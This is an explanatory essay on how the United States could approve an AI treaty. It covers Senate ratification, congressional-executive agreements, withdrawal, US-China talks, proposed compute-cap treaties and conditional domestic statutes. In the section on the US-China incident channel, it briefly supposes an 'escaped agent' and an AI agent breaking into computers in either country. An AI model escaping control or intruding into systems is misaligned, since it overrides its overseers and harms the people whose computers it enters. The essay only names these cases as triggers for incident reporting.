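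The Senate votes on a "resolution of ratification", to which senators can attach conditions, according to the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records*. If all 100 senators vote, the resolution needs 67 votes. In the new Senate, that means every Democrat and 11 Republicans, the same as for a veto override. The Republican votes should be easier to get for a treaty, because a Republican president would be asking for them instead of opposing the override.

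Conditions take several forms. A reservation limits what the United States agrees to, an understanding states how it interprets a clause, and a declaration records the Senate's position on a related matter. The president must accept all of them to ratify the treaty, and the other countries must accept any reservation that changes what they agreed to.

Amendments need only a simple majority, according to a Senate procedure manual from the Government Publishing Office. A majority could therefore defeat a treaty without voting against it, by attaching a condition that the other side would never accept. In an AI treaty, senators might require the president to certify every year that China was complying. That requirement would be sensible if inspectors could check compliance, but otherwise it would defeat the treaty.

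After the Senate consents, the president ratifies the treaty by signing a formal document and delivering it to the other parties or to an official who keeps the records. He can still refuse. Congress can enact a bill over a veto, but it can't ratify a treaty over the president's objection. Until January 2029, the United States can't join an AI treaty that Trump doesn't want.

### Why the House would have a say

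Some treaties are self-executing, meaning American courts can apply them as soon as they take effect. Others create a duty between governments but do not change domestic law until Congress passes implementing legislation. Mulligan reports that lower courts have treated treaty provisions that spend money as needing such legislation, and have suggested the same for provisions that create crimes or raise taxes.

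An AI treaty with any force would need the House to agree to at least some of its provisions. If it capped training compute and let inspectors visit data centres, for example, the House would have to agree to pay the inspectors, give them a right of entry and punish companies that refused them. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to fund a treaty the Senate had approved, while James Madison argued that it could use its own judgment. No court has settled whether the House has a duty to agree.

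When a treaty needs new legislation, the Senate usually waits until the implementing bill is ready, or consents on condition that Congress passes one. This keeps the United States from violating the treaty as soon as it joins, but it adds a step at which the treaty can stall. In 1992 the Senate consented to the Basel Convention, which restricts trade in hazardous waste. Congress never passed the implementing legislation, and the United States has never joined.

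The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, before Congress had passed a law to implement it. The implementing act, which prosecutors later used against Carol Anne Bond, followed in October 1998. For those 18 months the country had international duties it could not fully carry out, and inspectors did not begin visiting American chemical companies until 2000. A similar gap would do more harm to an AI treaty, because developers could release several generations of models before anyone had the power to inspect them.

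### The Senate's record

| Agreement | Signed | Senate vote | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | September 1987 | 83–0, March 1988 | 56 | Approved with 27 to spare |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | 74–26, April 1997 | 67 | Approved with 7 to spare |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | September 1996 | 48–51, October 1999 | 66 | Rejected, 18 short |
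| New START (nuclear arms) | April 2010 | 71–26, December 2010 | 65 | Approved with 6 to spare |

The Senate rarely rejects a treaty outright. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements*, the United States signed around 20 agreements in 60 years that affected its own weapons programmes or military activities, and the Senate voted down only one, a treaty banning nuclear tests. In three other cases, it never voted on a treaty it would probably have rejected, and only one of those cases led to a renegotiated text.

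Ronald Reagan supported the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and so did DuPont, the largest American producer of those chemicals. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, and a worldwide rule meant foreign competitors would have to switch too. The chemical industry also supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because countries that stayed out would face trade restrictions. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, had signed the convention, which helped Bill Clinton win the votes of 29 Republican senators four years later. Clinton also accepted 28 conditions.

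The test ban had none of these advantages. Clinton submitted it in September 1997, and the Foreign Relations Committee did nothing with it for two years. On 1 October 1999, the Senate agreed to take it up within days, and it voted on 13 October. Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* records 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Only four Republicans voted for it, according to The Japan Times' *The shortsighted U.S. Senate* (1999). Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small tests, or that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. Twelve days was too little time for the White House to answer those doubts or offer anything in return. Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* notes that it was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles.

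Barack Obama had more time to bargain over New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The leading sceptic was Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who had organised the defeat of the test ban. Republicans gained six Senate seats in the November 2010 election, and Kyl then announced that he did not expect the treaty to be finished that year. After his announcement, a Senate staffer told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up". Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons. The last Republican votes came when the treaty's managers accepted two amendments to the resolution, according to The Hill's *Senate ratifies long-stalled nuclear arms treaty with strong bipartisan support*. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with three senators absent, according to Senate Democrats' *Senate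 Roll Call Vote #00298*. Kyl voted no anyway, but 13 other Republicans voted yes. Thirteen Republican votes would be enough to pass an AI treaty in 2027 if every Democrat supported it.

President Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate for a vote. In July 1997, while governments were still negotiating it, the Senate resolved by 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The resolution was not binding, but it showed how little support such an agreement would have in the Senate. The finished protocol set limits for 38 richer countries and none for China. Industries with high emissions had lobbied hard against it, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Kyoto Protocol Can Tell Us About How Treaties Are Made* describes their argument that it would make American companies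 less competitive.

The Senate would almost certainly oppose an AI treaty that left China free to train larger models, as it opposed Kyoto. It would be more likely to approve one that bound China and had the support of the main American developers, as it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, if senators believed inspectors could catch a violation. Industry support is possible, since several developers have endorsed a slower pace, but they have not yet had to consider an actual treaty that would cost them money.

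The two-thirds rule did not decide the best-known failures on this list. The test ban fell short of a simple majority, and Kyoto had no visible support. The rule did decide other votes, since by Hathaway's count 12 of the 21 treaties the Senate had rejected by 2008 won a majority. It may also keep some treaties from ever being proposed. Estes Kefauver, who later sponsored the 1962 drug law, told the House in 1945 that fear of rejection "prevents desirable treaties from being conceived".

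### Agreements that need fewer votes

Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90% of the international agreements the United States makes are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law but do not go through the Article II treaty process. Governments also sign many texts that are not legally binding.

| Form | Approval in the US | Can it bind a company? | Who can end it |
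|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of senators present | Usually only with a further statute | In practice, the president alone |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A statute passed by both houses | Yes, through that statute | Probably the president, but the statute stays until Congress repeals it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Only where existing law already gives the power | Any president |
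| Non-binding text | The president alone | No | Any president |

In a congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress approve the deal by ordinary legislation. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way. Congress can authorise such an agreement in advance or approve it after the president negotiates it. A bill to approve an AI agreement would normally need the votes of 60 senators to end debate, seven fewer than a treaty needs, and a majority in the House.

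Trade agreements have often needed even fewer votes. Under trade promotion authority, which expired in 2021, Congress set the goals of a negotiation and demanded regular consultation. In return, it promised a prompt vote on the agreement and its implementing law together, without amendments or a filibuster. A similar arrangement for AI would let a foreign government negotiate knowing that senators could not rewrite the text afterward. But Congress would first have to pass a law setting it up, which senators could filibuster or the president could veto. Senators who disagree over AI policy may also be reluctant to give up their best means of blocking an agreement.

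A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, whose limits the courts have not clearly defined. Presidents have used these agreements to settle financial claims against foreign governments and to end American involvement in the Vietnam War. But lower courts have held that a conflicting statute overrides a sole executive agreement on matters the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as commerce. A president who promised another country that American companies would stop training large models would therefore need an existing law that let him stop them.

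Non-binding texts are even easier to make, and presidents use them for serious matters. Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists a memorandum of understanding with Iran, signed in June 2026, and a multilateral "political understanding" on the responsible military use of AI. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding texts to Congress and explain its authority for them. Each time, it has cited the president's constitutional authority to represent the country in foreign affairs. The reporting rule exempts texts made under the Pentagon's or the intelligence agencies' authority, so Congress might not learn of an understanding about military AI from these reports.

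### Are agreements approved by both houses more reliable?

Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued that the United States should use congressional-executive agreements for nearly everything it now does by treaty. She argued partly that the treaty process is less democratic, because it excludes the House and lets senators representing about 8% of the population block a treaty. It also gives the decisive vote to the 67th senator, who is far from the middle. On a standard scale of senators' ideology, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the 51st senator in 2005–06 stood at 0.217 and the 67th at 0.433. Most other countries approve international agreements the same way they pass domestic laws.

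She also argues that agreements approved by both houses are more reliable commitments than treaties, even though they need fewer senators' votes. A single statute can both approve the agreement and make it enforceable in court, so the United States is less likely to accept a duty it fails to implement. That statute also remains law if a president later abandons the agreement. She limits this claim to agreements that Congress approves after seeing the text, because a general authorisation in advance shows much less about what legislators will support.

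Lisa Martin, a political scientist, had argued to the contrary that a president who accepts the trouble of a two-thirds Senate vote shows other governments that the country is serious. Hathaway replies that Martin's study grouped agreements approved by Congress with those the president made alone, which obviously take less effort and so are weaker signals of commitment. This is a good reply, but it doesn't fully refute the older idea that a promise supported by 67 senators is harder for the next majority to abandon.

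For AI, Hathaway's point about enforcement is the stronger one. The purpose of an agreement would be to control private companies, so Congress would have to legislate anyway, and approving and implementing the agreement in one bill avoids a separate vote that could fail. Her point about durability helps less, because an AI treaty would need an implementing statute too, and that statute would also stay in force if the president withdrew from the treaty.

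Major arms limits are the hardest case for Hathaway's proposal. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, thought treaties and congressional-executive agreements were generally interchangeable, but he expected doubts about using the latter for a major alliance or disarmament deal, which seems to call for the "dignity" of a treaty. John Yoo, a law professor who served in the Justice Department under George W. Bush, argued that arms control falls outside the powers the Constitution gives Congress and so requires a treaty. Hathaway considers his view of those powers too narrow. Yoo's argument looks even weaker for an agreement about commercial AI, which Congress can already regulate under its commerce power.

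The Senate has also defended its role. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and some other arms treaties, it declared that it would consider agreements limiting American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only as treaties. But Congress has not always required a treaty for arms limits. In 1972 it approved a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers by a joint resolution of both houses, as a stopgap while the two governments negotiated a permanent treaty.

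### Would limits on AI count as arms control?

A provision of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 (22 U.S.C. § 2573) forbids officials to commit the United States to reducing or limiting its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. It is more flexible than the Senate's declarations because legislation can take the place of a treaty.

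An agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, or to cap the models that armed forces may use, would probably fall under Section 2573. It is less clear whether the section would apply to a cap on commercial training. A chatbot is not an armament in any ordinary sense, and the section covers the forces and armaments "of the United States", not products that companies own. But the Pentagon buys models from the same companies, so if a cap prevented them from building a system the military planned to use for cyber operations, opponents could argue that the agreement indirectly limited American armaments.

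A court would probably reject that argument for a general limit on civilian developers, since almost any rule on steel, chips or aircraft engines would then count as arms control. The argument would be stronger if the agreement's stated purpose were to prevent a military advantage. Negotiators could exempt military systems to avoid the problem, but each country would then suspect the other of moving its largest training runs to the army.

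Section 2573 would matter most to a president who tried to act alone. An agreement that restricted companies would need a new statute anyway, and if that statute approved the agreement, it would also satisfy the section. A non-binding text probably falls outside the section because it creates no legal obligation. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by extending the rule to AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has barred presidents from joining certain other kinds of agreement without the Senate's consent or a statute.

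### How each form ends

The Constitution includes a procedure for making treaties but none for leaving them. In 1798 Congress cancelled four treaties with France by statute. For most of the 19th century Congress and the president shared the decision to leave a treaty, but from Franklin Roosevelt's time presidents increasingly acted alone. When Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, and four justices reasoned that the dispute was for Congress and the president to resolve. A lower court dismissed a similar suit after George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

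In 2020 the Justice Department claimed a broader power. It concluded that the president alone can decide to withdraw from a treaty, and that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites. Courts have not endorsed a power that broad, but they have also declined to stop a withdrawal, so a president can withdraw from a treaty that 67 senators approved without asking Congress.

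Congressional-executive agreements are only slightly safer from withdrawal by a president. The department's view in 2018 was that Trump could leave NAFTA by himself because the statute approving it did not restrict withdrawal. Congress could therefore write a restriction into such a statute, though the department's later opinion suggests that a president might ignore it. Even if Congress cannot block a withdrawal, delaying it can be useful. When Congress authorised membership of the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to withdraw on one year's notice. Trump gave notice in 2020, and Joe Biden cancelled it before the year was up.

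If a president withdraws from an agreement, whether companies must still obey its limits depends mostly on the wording of the domestic law. Suppose the agreement caps training runs at 10^27 operations. If the implementing statute forbids anyone to exceed 10^27 operations, the cap remains until Congress repeals it, which would normally take 60 senators. If the statute instead enforces "the limits in the agreement", the cap could disappear with the agreement. Legislators might reasonably prefer the second wording, because few members would vote to restrain American companies after China had stopped complying. A compromise would keep the domestic cap for a year after withdrawal, giving Congress time to decide.

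Agreements that a president makes alone last only as long as presidents want them. Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without a vote in Congress, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. A company deciding whether to build a large data centre would give very little weight to such a promise.

### Approval in China, Britain and the European Union

No other major party to an AI treaty would face a hurdle like the Senate's. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, by a majority of its members. The Communist Party's leaders make the real decision beforehand, so a vote against them is very unlikely. In Britain, ministers can ratify a treaty after leaving it before Parliament for 21 sitting days. Parliament doesn't have to vote, but the House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting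 against it. If the treaty requires a change in domestic law, ministers also need an Act of Parliament. In the EU, the Council authorises negotiations and later concludes the agreement, usually by the same qualified majority that passes laws. The European Parliament must also consent to most important agreements, by a simple majority. If a treaty covers matters that belong to the member states, such as defence, each of the 27 may have to ratify it separately, which can take years.

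### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One binding treaty on AI already exists, but it was still not in force at the end of 2025. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign it that September. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Biden left office without sending it to the Senate.

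The convention requires governments to make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. People significantly affected by a system should be able to find out about it and complain. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each government can either apply these duties or take "other appropriate measures", which leaves it a lot of freedom.

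The convention covers almost no frontier training. It sets no limit on compute, requires no licence and does not ban any model. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, and generally does not cover research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. Governments must consider whether certain uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but they may decide that none does.

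## Treaty or domestic statute, and which first?

The Council of Europe's convention barely covers frontier training, so a government that wants to limit training must negotiate a new agreement or start with its own law. Which should come first depends largely on how strict the limit is. An audit rule would reduce American developers' lead over Chinese ones only slightly, but a cap on training compute could eliminate it. The risk of losing that lead is the best reason for wanting a treaty first.

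### The argument for a treaty first

Supporters of putting a treaty first say that a limit in one country moves development abroad and lets rivals take the lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and they argue that a halt must cover every country to be effective. Anthropic's Dario Amodei shares part of this worry. According to Common Dreams, he said in September 2026 that the "toughest aspect of our situation" was what to do if China did not honour a slowdown.

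The fear that developers will move abroad is the weaker part of the argument. Congress can regulate American companies wherever they train, and a company that wanted to leave would need data centres abroad to house its chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to figures cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Trump has also said he will not let American companies build data centres in other countries (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

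The fear that rivals will catch up is more serious, but estimates of how far behind they are differ. In September Trump put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Finke uses a figure of about seven months. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public.

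Suppose the lead is six months. A 30-day government review before each release would make every American model a month late, cutting the lead to five months. The lead would stay at five months as long as developers could train the next model during the review. A pause on training would eliminate the lead in six months. The treaty-first argument is therefore strong against a unilateral pause but weak against a review or an audit.

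### The argument for a statute first

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that countries first regulate their own developers and then let an international agency harmonise and monitor the national rules. Supporters of this order argue that treaty talks are slow, that a state cannot verify what it doesn't regulate at home, and that passing a law shows good faith.

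The second is the most convincing. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large companies to report serious incidents. Washington can't reliably warn Beijing about an escaped agent if OpenAI has no duty to tell Washington. The same applies to inspections. Governments already controlled the missiles they promised to limit, but private companies own the American data centres.

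Slow talks are a good reason not to wait for a treaty, although Congress has been slow too. The good-faith argument is the weakest of the three. China's commerce ministry said in September that the United States was "seeking to monopolize computing power", according to Common Dreams. An audit law for American companies would do little to change that view while Washington was tightening limits on chip exports.

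Many people want a domestic statute and a treaty at the same time. Bernie Sanders, who is sponsoring a domestic ban on superintelligence, has also urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI development. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and seek an international ban. Pursuing both makes sense for a ban on something nobody has built yet, because companies would give up less current business than under a cap on ordinary training.

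### Two-level games

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other and each also needs approval at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that a country would approve its "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators have settled everything except how many times a year American inspectors may visit Chinese data centres. China's leaders will accept at most 12 visits. Each senator has a minimum number of visits and will vote for any agreement that meets it. If the senators are ranked from least to most demanding, the 51st requires at least 10 visits, the 60th at least 12 and the 67th at least 14.

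| Approval rule in the Senate | Fewest visits that can pass | Deals China would also accept |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (51) | 10 | 10, 11 or 12 visits |
| Ending a filibuster (60) | 12 | 12 visits |
| Two thirds (67) | 14 | None |

Raising the threshold from half to two thirds removes the overlap even if nobody changes their mind. A high threshold can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate won't accept less. But if the other side cannot concede that much, there is no deal. Putnam also distinguished a government that breaks its word because it gains from cheating from one that cannot deliver because its legislature refuses. Bill Clinton's administration, which signed the Kyoto Protocol, is an example of the second.

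Negotiators can try to restore the overlap by adding something the other side wants. China might accept 14 visits in return for better American chips, but that offer would probably make the more hawkish senators demand even more visits. The US government is also moving away from such an offer. It tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

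Passing a statute first would change the number of visits each side would accept. If American developers already had to obey a compute cap, a treaty with the same cap would add little to their burden and would bind their Chinese competitors. The developers would have good reason to lobby for it, and the 67th senator might settle for 12 visits. But China would already have the American restraint it was bargaining for, and might offer only eight. Whether a statute makes a treaty easier depends on which effect is larger, and that probably varies with the rule. China gains little from American audits, so Congress would give up little leverage by requiring them, but it would give up much more by passing an unconditional cap.

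### What the president can block

A president who opposes limits on AI can stop a treaty completely, because Congress cannot negotiate or ratify one itself. The president can also make a statute harder to pass, but Congress can override a veto. If Congress waits for a treaty, it must wait for Trump to want one, or for his successor. Democrats who expect no help from Trump therefore have a strong reason to put a statute first, even if they think a treaty would work better.

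Trump's position is not entirely fixed. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA, but the next day he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". If he did submit a treaty, he could bring Republican senators with him. That would be the best political argument for putting a treaty first, but it depends on a policy change that nobody in Congress can bring about alone.

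### The ozone precedent

The protection of the ozone layer is the usual example of domestic rules leading to a treaty. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1978 US federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all aerosol sprays. They used existing statutes, including a 1976 law on toxic substances, so Congress did not have to vote on the ban itself. A few other countries, including Canada and Sweden, adopted similar bans.

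World production of CFCs fell and then rose again because other uses kept growing. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Meanwhile, an environmental group had sued to make the Environmental Protection Agency regulate the remaining uses. In 1986 the main American industry alliance endorsed international limits, partly because its members feared that the United States would otherwise restrict them alone.

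The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. It would take effect only after the countries that had joined numbered at least 11 and accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so no country had to make the cuts while most of the market stayed outside. It also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to phase out CFCs and told the EPA to speed up the phase-out if the protocol did.

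The ozone case partly supports both sides. The threat of domestic rules led American companies to support a treaty, as advocates of passing a statute first would expect. But the aerosol ban alone did not stop world production from growing, and only the Montreal Protocol curbed that growth.

The comparison between CFCs and AI fails in several ways. Manufacturers had cheap substitutes for CFCs in spray cans, while AI developers have no substitute for a more capable model. Any American cut in CFC emissions helped the ozone layer, whatever other countries did, but an American cap on AI training might prevent nothing if a laboratory elsewhere built the dangerous system. Limits on AI also raise the fear that rivals will gain a military advantage, which limits on CFCs did not.

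Finke says the crucial difference is speed, since ozone loss was slow and roughly linear. Nine years passed between the aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for nine years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 20,000 (3^9), and a compute cap set in the first year would be useless by the ninth.

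### What the proposed treaties contain

Campaigners have been drafting AI treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Three other proposals better show the choices negotiators would face.

| Proposal | Main limit | Who starts | How it ends |
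|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | No training above 10^24 operations | The United States and China; others join later | When superintelligence can be developed safely; a state can leave on 12 months' notice |
| Finke | A cap on training compute | NATO members and China | After five years, with a possible two-year extension; a state can leave on four months' notice |
| Belfield | National rules that an international agency certifies | States that regulate their own developers | A state that loses certification loses imported chips |

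MIRI's draft is the strictest of these. Its threshold of 10^24 operations is a hundredth of the one in California's law, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about four times that many. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Companies could keep using existing models, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. A council with the United States and China as its first members would govern the agreement.

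The draft would also restrict research into better training algorithms, which would let developers make more capable models under the same cap. Each government would have to create an agency to police that research and pass any statutes needed to punish violations. So even this treaty plan requires a good deal of domestic law. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would face serious First Amendment challenges. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest reaching the agreement in stages, beginning with transparency.

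Finke focuses on how an agreement should end, which most other proposals neglect. He surveyed eight past treaty regimes, on subjects from warships to greenhouse gases, and found that none had a test for deciding when the treaty had achieved its purpose. Their provisions mainly cover how an unhappy member can leave. He recommends a new organisation that would spend five years working out when larger training runs would be safe. If governments could not agree on its conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. This is a weakness in the plan, because a country that wanted to resume training might only have to keep disagreeing.

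He based his four-month notice period on how long the fastest data centre construction takes. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead of that country. MIRI's 12-month period would give the remaining members longer to respond to a departure, but a government that felt threatened might cheat instead of waiting a year. Past treaties vary just as much. New START required three months' notice, and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons requires 12.

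Belfield proposes domestic regulation, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, an agreement on chips, and a joint development project run by the United States and its allies. Under the chip agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its national rules. This gives governments an immediate reason to join and doesn't require worldwide agreement at the start.

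The chip agreement would have less influence over China, which is building its own supply. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy, though he thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. Belfield also assumes that AI progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of compute, and accepts that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms changed that.

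### Where the US–China talks stand

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but that effort stalled. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start again. The talks planned for September would be the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump's administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

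The day before Xi was due to begin his September visit to Washington, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement. They wanted common standards for developing and testing models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying compliance, according to extracts in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause and said that talks should not delay safeguards at home. Seventeen senators are about a quarter of the number needed to approve a treaty, and no Republican signed the letter.

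The summit produced much less than the senators wanted. The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November and to set up the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Triolo suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Trump said the day the results came out that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

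In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a broader and vaguer account, saying that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure AI "remains under human control". VOA reported that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump gave no details of the "joint guardrails" either. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

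None of this limits what a company may train. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks should stay modest anyway, with experts exchanging technical practices instead of negotiating an arms-control deal. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. If they are right, a treaty that caps training is years away at best, and Congress would leave developers without federal duties by waiting for one.

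### Making a statute depend on other countries

Congress could also pass a statute whose limits depend on what other countries do. A cap could take effect once China adopted a similar one, tighten as other governments tightened theirs, or lapse if they stopped complying. This would address the fear of falling behind, and Congress could vote on it without waiting for a treaty.

Laws that depend on another country's conduct have a long history. In 1810, when Britain and France were at war and seizing American ships, Congress reopened trade with both. If one stopped the seizures and the other did not follow within three months, the law would restore restrictions on trade with the other. Napoleon's foreign minister announced that France would stop, and President James Madison accepted the promise and restored the restrictions on Britain. France went on seizing ships. The Supreme Court upheld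 this kind of arrangement in *Cargo of the Brig Aurora* (1813), so the legal basis for a conditional AI law is fairly good. But Congress should make the condition depend on what Chinese developers do, since China could pass a law and not enforce it.

The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments are a better model for limits that tighten, because they also required the stricter rule to apply if the statute and the Montreal Protocol conflicted. The European Union promised to cut greenhouse gases by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" commitments, but it never adopted the higher target. An AI statute would need a more precise test than "comparable", such as a named compute limit and a right of inspection.

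A clause that lets a cap lapse would reassure hawks, but it would also give companies a reason to accuse China of cheating, and a president who disliked the cap could suspend it on weak evidence. Congress could require published findings and limit any suspension to 90 days unless both houses voted to extend it. A president with sole power to certify Chinese compliance could also keep the cap from starting by withholding certification. If each country's law delayed its cap until the other's had begun, neither cap would ever start, so both laws would need to name a common date.

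A sensible statute would attach these conditions only to the expensive limits. Audits, incident reports and a short government review could begin at once, and officials could pass the reports on through the incident channel. The compute cap could wait for China. Congress would still struggle to tell when the condition had been met. Scher and colleagues think reliable checks on chip use would, for now, probably require inspectors with physical access to the chips, and they could enter Chinese data centres only with China's agreement. The president would have to negotiate that agreement.
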